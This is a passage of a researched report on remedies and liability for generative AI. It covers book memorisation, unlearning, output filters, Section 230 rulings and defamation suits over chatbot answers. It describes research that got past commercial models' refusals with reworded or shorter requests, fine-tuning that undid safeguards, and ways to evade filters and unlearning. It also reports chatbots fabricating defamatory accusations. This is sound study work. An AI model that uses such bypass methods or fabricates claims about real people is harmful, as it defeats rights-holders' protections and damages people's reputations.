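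Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and of the first Harry Potter novel. When the researchers supplied the preceding words, passages covering 43 per cent of *Harry Potter* had at least an even chance of appearing. The figure was 0.12 per cent for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The researchers then gave the model only the start of *Harry Potter*'s first sentence, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and used a method that searches for the most probable text instead of drawing at random. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

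The amount a model memorises also depends on its developer. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4 and 6 per cent. Duplicate copies in the training data make memorisation more likely, so a developer can reduce the problem by removing duplicates before anyone complains.

### Extraction from commercial systems

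Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its parameters private. They also train the model to decline requests for copyrighted text and add filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested these measures on four commercial systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each system the opening words of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. They tried thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. A novel published in July 2025, too late to be in any of the models' training data, served as a control and yielded nothing.

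Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 declined, so the researchers sent altered versions of the request until one worked. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| System | Complied at once | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 95.8% | $119.97 |
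| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | Yes | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between systems, so the results can't be used to rank them. *Harry Potter* was also an extreme case. Most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less, though Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but its refusals were inconsistent, and an identical request sometimes succeeded after a delay. It may therefore have memorised more than the 4 per cent the researchers extracted. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the problem in September 2025. Three months later the method still worked on some of the systems.

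A company's safeguards can also fail when customers fine-tune its model, which means training it further on their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books outside the fine-tuning examples. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the books. Afterwards, the longest verbatim passage from the three models exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to elicit text by more than thirty other authors.

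Liu and colleagues also report that the models reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of a book, but Cooper, who co-wrote both studies described above, disputes that figure. The figure includes any run of at least five matching words, pooled from 100 answers for each excerpt, so phrases like "two cups on the table" can match by chance. The prompts were summaries of the same excerpts, so they may have supplied some of the words. A breakdown in the current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* largely supports the criticism. In the tests on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 77 per cent of matched words were in runs of five to nine, and under 6 per cent in runs of 50 or more. There were exceptions, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where long runs covered 69 per cent of the book.

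Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine. These alone show that training GPT-4o to decline such requests did not remove the books from its parameters. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". A German court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* and an English court in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* gave different answers to the legal question of whether stored text of this kind makes the model itself a copy.

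### Retraining without the data

The most thorough way to remove a book from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can locate one training example among a model's parameters and cut it out. Researchers therefore treat retraining as the "gold standard."

Retraining a model from scratch without the deleted data is often prohibitively expensive, because the developer has to discard the old model and repeat the whole training run. A company could handle many deletion requests in one retraining, but some people would then wait a long time, and California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a request, with one extension. Some cheaper methods confine each piece of data to one part of the system, so that only that part needs retraining. Developers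 have to adopt these methods before the original training, so they don't help with existing models.

A company with unlimited money would still have to decide what to delete. If a woman asks an image company to remove her photographs, the company has to find them among billions of pictures that nobody has sorted by person, then decide whether to delete family photographs and pictures where she is in the background. Removing a book is similarly difficult because other people quote it. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model could still reproduce four short passages from the book, all well-known quotations, including one from the Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama.

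A retrained model can also produce something very like the deleted material. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It still learned to draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse from licensed photographs that people had taken at Disney World. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem for privacy, in which a model that has never seen a person's medical record may still infer an illness from data about similar people and details in the user's prompt.

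Whether this counts as failure depends on the complaint. If a person objects that a company used their data without consent, retraining may be a complete remedy, regardless of what the new model can infer. Retraining may not help with a fabricated statement, because the training data may never have contained it. In one version of the Jane Roe example in the previous section, the false accusation came from two accurate pages about different women, and in another it came from no page at all. Deleting accurate pages about Roe might even make fabrication more likely, since the model would have less information about her.

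### Unlearning

Unlearning methods adjust an existing model's parameters so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Ordinary training makes the correct next token more probable. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, makes that token less probable in the unwanted text, called the forget set. This can also damage the model's performance on other material, so other methods also train on a retain set of material that the model should still handle well. Preference optimisation trains the model to favour a different reply, such as saying that it does not know.

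*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of such methods as a copyright remedy. It used "copyright takedown" for any step that stops a finished model from producing text too similar to a work on a blocklist, and noted that the term has no formal legal meaning. It judged each method by how similar the output remained to the protected text, how useful the model remained, and how much the method slowed it down. Usefulness included knowledge of facts from the protected works, because copyright covers an author's wording and not the facts. A method removes too much if, in blocking a newspaper article, it also stops the model from stating who won the election the article reported.

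To test the methods on memorised text, they trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to memorise CNN articles and then applied each method. The table gives selected results. The win rate is the chance that a method's output was less similar to the original article than that of another method chosen at random, so it compares the methods and does not measure the share of passages blocked.

| Method | Win rate against copying | Score on facts in the blocked articles (out of 100) | General quality (out of 10) | Speed |
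|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to infringe copyright | 54.1% | 33.4 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree (word-matching filter) | 24.8% | 36.2 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD (lowers the probability of blocked text) | 41.7% | 40.5, but 5.7 at worst | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning by gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning by preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

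Unlearning reduced copying the most but also damaged the models the most. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with training on a retain set, cut the model's score on the facts by more than half and its general quality by about two thirds. The unlearned models ran at full speed, but finding workable settings beforehand took a lot of computation. A plain instruction worked surprisingly well, though some long passages were still reproduced verbatim. The models were small by today's standards, and researchers have since improved the methods.

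Bogen and colleagues object to the word "unlearning" because it covers both removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs. Most methods for generative AI only suppress outputs, making them less likely without guaranteeing that the information is gone. Suppression would probably not satisfy a law that requires deleting the data. Deletion would not be enough under a law that forbids certain outputs, since the model may still produce something similar.

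### Whether unlearned content returns

If a method only suppresses information, later changes to the model may bring it back. One routine change is quantisation, in which companies compress a finished model by rounding its parameters to save memory. Unlearning tends to move the parameters only slightly, and rounding can cancel the difference. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that compression weakens the unlearning more than it weakens the model's general usefulness. A compressed model could therefore remain useful while regaining the text it was supposed to lose.

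Further training can have the same effect. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which retraining an unlearned model on related material, or on part of the forget set, brought back the lost knowledge. Rephrasing a question or translating it into another language can also be enough, without any change to the model, according to studies that *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) summarises. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that after unlearning in one language, certain other languages were better for drawing out the content.

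Information about a person is harder to remove than a passage, which is one sequence of words, because a model links the person to an employer, a town, relatives and events, and a question about any of these may lead back to the person. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) describes this as a particular weakness of unlearning: the extra training may change how the model retrieves knowledge about a person or other entity without eliminating it.

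Some newer methods appear to keep removed text from returning after compression. In tests on the Harry Potter novels, *GROM* (2026) reports almost no verbatim recall while the model could still answer questions from a fan wiki, and the result held after compression. Under the same test, an older method, SimNPO, lost most of its effect, and recall rose from near zero back towards its original level. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also kept recall low after compression to four bits per parameter. But each result comes from the researchers who designed the method, and GROM's tests used models of about 7 billion parameters. A method that works after compression may also still fail against retraining or translation.

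Takedown requests also keep coming, and the effects of repeated unlearning accumulate. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an experiment that removed several Harry Potter books from a model in three successive rounds. Because the books have so much in common, each removal affected the next, and with existing methods the model's usefulness fell sharply. The paper's proposed method reduced the damage. But three rounds on one series of novels provide little evidence of how unlearning would work for a large provider, which might receive thousands of requests. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* reported no known widespread use of unlearning in publicly released models as of June 2026.

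### Output filters

Output filters are much cheaper than retraining or unlearning, and a company can adjust one the day a complaint arrives. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an optional filter that checks each suggestion and its surrounding code (about 150 characters) against public code and withholds the suggestion if it finds a match or near match.

A filter needs some record of a protected work to recognise it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro withheld text in experiments by Liu and colleagues, it returned an empty response with the book's title and the position of the match. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books for the filter. Similarly, a company asked to erase a person's address may have to keep the address in order to block it.

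Filters that match exact wording are easy to get past, even by accident. MemFree, one of the methods Wei and colleagues tested, checks whether the next token would complete a sequence on the blocklist and, if so, substitutes the next most probable one. The model often produced a small misspelling or an extra space, then continued the protected text. Ahmed and colleagues got past some commercial safeguards by asking for shorter responses. Matching by meaning would catch more, but no program can reliably decide whether two works are "substantially similar" in the legal sense, or whether a passage is a parody the law allows.

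A filter also works only where the provider runs the system. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one, and the developer cannot change copies that have already been downloaded. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B more than 105,000 times from one website in May 2025.

Developers can also block too much. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. The technology news site Ars Technica reported the same behaviour for several other names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT was soon able to write it again.

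Filtering a name blocks far more than the false statement. Hood had helped to expose the bribery, but the filter blocked ChatGPT from outputting that too, or anything about other people called Brian Hood. Outsiders could also use name filters to interfere with conversations. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that a blocked name hidden in an image as faint text could halt a conversation. Volokh's table of false assertions would avoid most of these problems, but matching an assertion is much harder than matching a name.

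### Removal as a rate

When a host deletes a file, anyone can confirm that that copy is gone by visiting its address. Researchers can test removal from a generative model only by measuring how often the material still appears in its output.

**Illustration, with invented figures.** A chatbot produces a certain passage once in every million answers, and it gives a billion answers a year. The passage will appear about 1,000 times. The provider then adds a filter that catches 99 per cent of appearances, which leaves about 10:

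1,000,000,000 × (1 / 1,000,000) × (1 − 0.99) = 10

By most engineering standards this is an excellent filter, but ten people still receive the passage. The filter is also very hard to check from outside, because the passage now appears only once in a hundred million answers. A tester would need about 300 million answers without the passage to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than that. Without the provider's records, neither the person who complained nor a court can tell whether the remedy has worked.

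The real rate would also depend on what people ask. The probabilities that Cooper and colleagues calculated apply to someone who has already typed the preceding 50 tokens, which few ordinary users do. But a filter that misses a particular paraphrase once will probably miss it again, and a user who finds such a paraphrase can share it.

Takedown has never worked perfectly for hosts either. Users upload the same film again under another title, much as the advertisement in *Zeran* reappeared. Over a year, the availability of a pirated film on a video site is also a rate. Some hosts filter repeat uploads, and their filters make the same kinds of mistakes as a chatbot's filters.

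Removed material comes back differently on a host than in a generator. On a host, someone has to post it again, and the host can close that person's account or the victim can sue them. The new copy has an address, so a second notice can identify it. A generator can produce the passage again without anyone uploading it or asking for it, and the new copy may exist only in a private conversation that the victim never sees. A notice can therefore get a particular copy removed from a host, even if it has to be repeated, but it can only prompt a generator's developer to try to make the output rarer.

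The law can still require that effort. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge a company's suppression of personal data by whether its effort was reasonable, and to test it by how hard the data is to extract afterwards. For copyright, Cooper and colleagues would place more responsibility on the developer when simple prompts produce the protected text, and more on the user who runs thousands of prompts to get it. Both approaches depend on how easily the content can be extracted rather than whether the provider removed it. Technical tests can measure how often content leaks, but someone still has to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

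## US court rulings on immunity for generated content

Before a US judge considers whether a company did enough to suppress harmful output, the company may argue that Section 230 bars the claim. Courts in California apply the "material contribution" test from the Roommates.com case, which asks whether the service helped make the content unlawful. Editing the content is not enough by itself. The judges in that case thought a site could correct a user's spelling and stay immune, but would lose immunity if it removed the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting.

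The Roommates.com opinion also protects "neutral tools". Eric Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* criticizes the opinion for using that phrase five times without defining it. In 2009 a federal judge applied the idea to Google, which had suggested keywords to advertisers who ran fraudulent ads, and upheld its immunity because the advertisers chose whether to use the suggestions. Newer advertising tools go beyond suggesting keywords and write the ad text.

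### Meta's advertising tools

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, learned in 2019 that scammers were running Facebook ads that used his name and face to promote fake cryptocurrency investments. He complained repeatedly to Facebook, then sued in 2021. A California state court dismissed the suit the next year, mainly because of Section 230. Forrest amended his complaint, and Meta moved the case to federal court, where Judge Casey Pitts ruled in June 2024 that much of it could proceed.

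Forrest now alleged that the scammers supplied only basic material and that Meta's software "ultimately determines what the completed, paid-for ads will look like", partly by using generative AI to adapt them to likely customers. Meta denied this, but a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Pitts also treated Section 230 as a defence that Meta had to establish. Meta therefore had to show from Forrest's own complaint that the scammers alone had provided the ads, or that its additions were unrelated to what made them unlawful, and it could not. Pitts acknowledged that Forrest did "not clearly allege" how the tools worked, but thought it enough that they could have contributed to the illegality. Goldman objects that other judges would have made Forrest say exactly what Meta added before allowing discovery, the costly stage at which each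 side must hand over evidence.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* made more detailed allegations. They had lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. Ads on Facebook and Instagram led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to buy China Liberal Education Holdings shares that became nearly worthless. Some of the ads showed Savita Subramanian, a senior Bank of America strategist, apparently offering free stock tips. The plaintiffs counted at least 86 variations of these ads and attributed them to three Meta tools, according to the extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

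| Tool | What it does | Who supplies the words and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible Format | Selects images and other content, the layout and where the ad appears | The advertiser |
| Dynamic Creative | Combines the advertiser's images, text and audio differently for each viewer | The advertiser, in combinations that Meta's software chooses |
| Advantage+ Creative | Rewrites text, alters images and adds buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group | Partly Meta's generative model |

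On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for the Northern District of California refused Meta immunity. He reasoned that the ads were unlawful because of their false statements, so if Meta's model wrote some of those statements, Meta was a content provider too. Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that all the offending content came from the scammers. Seeborg cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Meta's Advantage+ Creative for an ad asking whether users were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced ads with those words, but also new ones promising "steady weekly income with our proven system", though the journalist had not mentioned any system. Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the user's "inspiration", but held that the added language was "still the creation of Meta". He thus rejected the argument about prompts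 that Miers made in 2023.

The experiment showed what the tool could do, but not what it had done for these scammers. Seeborg left open, as questions of fact, whether the scammers had used the tool as the plaintiffs alleged and whether Meta's model wrote any of the statements that deceived the victims. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests reading the decision as a rule that the immunity covers verbatim copies of a user's text but not new material, which is close to the line Bambauer and Surdeanu drew.

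Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think Seeborg went further than he had to. If a company only contributes to an unlawful ad, a plaintiff would usually have to prove that the company knew of the fraud. But a company that creates the ad may be directly liable, and intent does not matter under the federal false advertising statute. They also argue that a generative tool is neutral because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers, but such a tool can still add a false promise that no advertiser wrote.

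Seeborg's treatment of knowledge is just as important for generators. The plaintiffs accused Meta of aiding fraud, which requires actual knowledge of the particular wrong. Seeborg called the ads "facially ridiculous" and thought a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent once they had passed its review system. Meta said it relied heavily on software for the review, an answer Seeborg found "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software. He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked its tool for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits. The older law assumed that a service could not be expected to know about an item before someone complained. That assumption is weaker for a generator, which has to process a request before it can write anything, but this doesn't mean that anyone at the company knows what the software has processed.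 *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) criticises the ruling on this ground, and adds that it penalises Meta for reviewing ads automatically when Meta could have chosen not to review them at all.

Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June 2026, under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which blocks many state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying shares. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defence by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the 1998 Act. Goldman reports that in July another federal judge applied the same reasoning to two similar suits. As a result, no court determined what Meta's model had written for the scammers.

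*Forrest* continued into discovery, which showed that Meta had not kept important data on how its tools altered the ads. In August 2026 the court found Meta grossly negligent, saying that any reasonable social media company would know such data were central to its own Section 230 defence. Where the delivery records are incomplete, the court will now presume that users saw every alteration Meta's system created for an ad. Meta may not exploit gaps in Forrest's evidence that the missing data could have filled, and it must pay his legal costs for the dispute. After this order, a company that expects to be sued takes a considerable risk if it keeps no record of where a sentence came from, although companies had previously seemed to benefit from not keeping one.

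American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* reports that Goldman regards the *Forrest* and *Bouck* rulings as outliers. The rulings do not bind other judges, and they rest on then unproven allegations.

### AI that moderates or recommends

In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024), the same federal court held that X kept its immunity even though it used generative AI to moderate posts. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the court found no authority for treating a service differently because it moderates with AI. The ruling fits the material contribution test because X's software evaluated posts that users had written, and any harm came from a decision about those posts, not from new text.

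Seeborg drew the same distinction in *Suddeth v. Meta*, which he decided on the same day as *Bouck*. Scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses in similar investment ads, but the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, not that its AI had written them. Seeborg held that this was only "facilitation", that the targeting tools were content neutral, and that Meta was immune.

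Appeals courts have ruled on whether Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations, but not on whether it protects generated text. In the Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), decided on 3 November, a woman alleged that Instagram's algorithms connected sex traffickers with vulnerable people. In a non-precedential decision, the judges held that Section 230 barred her trafficking claim, because she could not avoid the immunity by describing a complaint about users' content as one about algorithms. The Third Circuit had taken the opposite view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), where a child's personalised feed included a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge", and treated the feed as TikTok's own expression. A New York appeals court rejected that approach in 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). If choosing other people's videos makes the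 resulting feed a company's own speech, writing new sentences presumably does too. But a court that protects recommendations may still refuse to protect generated text. In August 2026 Crowell & Moring still described the status of such output as an issue of first impression, meaning that courts had no precedent to follow.

### Defamation by chatbots

The chatbot companies have mostly fought defamation suits without Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzling from the group. Riehl established within 90 minutes that this was untrue. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after discovery but before any trial. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out several independent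 grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI had warned him about errors, he had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data.
- Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. The court held that releasing a model known to make mistakes is not negligent in itself, since that rule would amount to strict liability.
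- Walters was a public figure and could not show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut this.
- He conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

The case was too weak to be a good guide to other cases. The court would have faced a harder question if a reader had believed the accusation or an employer had acted on it. Goldman observes that such lawsuits are pointless if warnings about hallucinations are always enough, and that a standard based on industry practice favours OpenAI because OpenAI largely sets that practice.

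Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained to Google several times before he sued it. In December 2023 he wrote on X that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained again in February 2024 and sent letters that reached Google's legal department on or after 31 July and 12 August 2025. His suit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not shown who read the statements, that Google acted with the required state of mind, or that he had suffered damage.

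On 24 July 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court rejected all three of Google's arguments. Section 230 was not among them, and Google conceded for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. On such a motion, Delaware judges ask only whether a plaintiff could possibly succeed, not whether success is probable. Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer note in a Hoover Institution discussion of the case that these rules are unusually permissive, so a court elsewhere might have dismissed the suit.

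Adams relied partly on notice. Neither side had given her the letters, so she didn't know which statements they mentioned, but she thought it possible that they had identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, who then did nothing. If Starbuck proves this, the case will resemble Volokh's notice-and-blocking example, in which a company that ignores a specific complaint acts knowingly when its system repeats the falsehood.

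Adams was also willing to consider two statements that Starbuck says the chatbot generated. One was that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and the other was that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm people its executives disagreed with. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the chatbot unreliable while relying on its output. The number is very weak evidence, because a language model can produce a precise figure whether or not it has access to usage records. Adams did not find that the figure was accurate, but she declined to rule it out before discovery, when Google's records may show whether it is correct.

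A public figure must prove that the people at the company who were responsible for publishing the statement knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true. This requirement is harder to apply to Google because nobody there reads or approves an individual answer. Adams noted that there was almost no case law on how the requirement applies to AI, and left the question for later. She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had evidence about what the reader saw and believed, whereas Google's disclaimers were not yet in evidence. Delaware also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

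Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol, but dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

Wolf River Electric, a small solar contractor in Minnesota, may have the strongest evidence of damage. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts after seeing a claim in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Wolf River told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge ruled in January 2026 that it had acted too late, and Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI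 Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the case went back to state court. No ruling on immunity or liability had been reported by December 2026.

Suits over images may test Section 230 more directly. In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in a California federal court, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned photographs of them into sexual images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the suit as a possible test of the immunity. Other people had also sued xAI by July, when Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reported that the company was suing one of its own users. Under an indemnity clause in its terms of service, xAI wants him to cover the cost of lawsuits from people he allegedly victimised. The clause would help xAI if a court held the company liable,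 but a single user probably couldn't pay much.

### Why companies avoid the defence

In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, Tran (2026) wrote in April that no defendant had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. That overlooks *Bouck*, decided three weeks earlier, but it fits the best-known chatbot cases. Defendants often omit this defense because of the claims plaintiffs choose to bring. Quinn Emanuel finds that many plaintiffs sue over how a company designed its chatbot, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and such claims need not treat the company as a publisher of anyone's content.

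Tran sees a strategic reason for not raising Section 230 in defamation cases, where it would be an obvious defence. AI companies want courts to regard output as speech, which the First Amendment protects, and also want the option of using Section 230. Asking a court to apply Section 230 could lead it to examine what the output is and conclude that it isn't speech, and the company would then lose both protections. OpenAI could beat Walters on ordinary grounds without taking that risk.

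The two protections also conflict. Section 230 requires the company to argue that someone else provided the words, while the First Amendment argument is most natural if the words express the company's own choices. TikTok faced this problem in *Anderson*, where the Third Circuit reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, the platform can't call it third-party content under Section 230. An AI company that loses on Section 230 would also create a precedent that later plaintiffs could cite.

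### A defence to liability

The Section 230 defence became less useful on 10 August 2026, at least in federal courts in the western states. Thousands of suits accuse Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and of failing to protect children. A trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but let others proceed, and Meta appealed immediately. In federal court, a party usually cannot appeal until there is a final judgment. One exception covers rulings that conclusively decide an important issue, separate from the merits, that an appeals court could not effectively review later. Government officials can use this exception when a judge denies them immunity from suit, because they would lose the right not to stand trial if they had to wait until after the trial to appeal.

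In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for three judges that Section 230 provides a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial. A company that loses on that defence can appeal after final judgment. Meta's best textual argument was subsection (e)(3), under which "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law, but Nguyen read this as merely overriding such laws. She added that when Congress wants to spare a defendant from trial, it does so explicitly, as in an antitrust statute that grants a right not to bear the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016. Nguyen acknowledged that her own court had used the word "immunity" loosely for years.

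A company can still get a case dismissed at the start, as Meta did in *Suddeth*. If the trial judge refuses, the company generally has to go through discovery and perhaps a trial before it can appeal, unless the judge permits an earlier appeal. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), considers early dismissal the main benefit of the statute. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) worries less about Meta than about small services that cannot afford long lawsuits and may delete users' lawful posts to avoid them. The privacy group EPIC has the opposite concern, that parties could make cases longer and more expensive without limit if they could appeal each ruling separately.

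The Ninth Circuit's ruling is a greater risk to companies that generate content than to companies that host it. When someone sues over a Facebook post, the complaint usually shows that a user wrote the post, so the judge can apply Section 230 at once. When the text was generated, the judge may need evidence of what the user typed, what the system retrieved and what the model added, and the company must pay for discovery before it learns whether it has a defence. In the *Forrest* sanctions order, the court wrote that Meta's lawyers may have believed until June 2024 that Section 230 would end the case before any discovery, and called that belief "mistaken". The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not control appeals in state courts, where the *Starbuck* and *Wolf River* suits are.

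### Proposals to extend or deny protection

On 20 March 2026, four days before *Bouck*, the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It recommended that Congress set a single national standard and prevent states from holding AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". States would keep their laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it. Tran points out that if Congress did, courts might no longer need to decide whether Section 230 covers AI, since the new standard would protect developers directly. But courts would have to decide where a developer's design ends and a user's misconduct begins, and states might avoid imposing broad safety duties that a developer could challenge as liability for what users do.

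The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2023 would instead have removed the main immunity whenever the conduct behind a claim involved a service's use or provision of generative AI. Read literally, the bill could have covered moderation like X's in *Ryan*, although it kept the separate protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. According to Tran, a witness at a Senate hearing on 18 March 2026 warned that leaving Section 230 unreformed could let the fastest-moving companies set the terms for generative AI.

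The White House's proposal would help some defendants much more than others. Meta could argue that the scammers in *Bouck* were third parties who used its tool unlawfully, and xAI could say the same about people who make sexual images of children. Google would gain little in *Wolf River*, because the customers who looked up a solar company had done nothing unlawful.

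## German court rulings on false and infringing AI answers

A German court has ruled, at least provisionally, on a complaint much like Wolf River's. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I held Google directly responsible for false statements about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results (LG München I, 2026).

The publishers asked for an injunction, not damages, which made their case much simpler than an American libel suit. Under the German Civil Code, a court can order someone to stop infringing another's rights even if the infringer was not at fault. Companies as well as individuals can use this rule to protect their reputation. Because the publishers did not have to prove fault, the Munich judges did not have to decide what anyone at Google knew, the question that Judge Adams postponed in *Starbuck*.

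### Search engines in earlier German case law

German courts distinguish a direct interferer (*unmittelbarer Störer*), whose own conduct causes the harm, from an indirect interferer, who contributes to harm that someone else causes. An indirect interferer is liable only if it neglects a duty to check, and courts decide how much checking is reasonable. In injunction cases this distinction matters more than the DSA's safe harbour, which does not prevent injunctions.

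In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine operator is normally an indirect interferer for the pages it lists. The judges thought that a general duty to check those pages would threaten the existence of search engines, without which people could not make sensible use of the internet. They added that an operator usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages and so cannot investigate what they wrote. The operator has to act only after a specific notice of an infringement that is obvious at first glance.

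The same court had ruled on Google's autocomplete suggestions in 2013. Google's own software produces them from what earlier users have typed, so the court held Google responsible for them in principle, but expected it to act only after learning of a possible infringement. This rule is close to Volokh's notice-and-blocking.

### The overviews about the publishers

The claimants in Munich are a publishing house with twelve imprints and its subsidiary. The publishing house sells its publications through the online shop Verlagshaus24, and the subsidiary publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam") produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. A search on 26 January produced a similar text.

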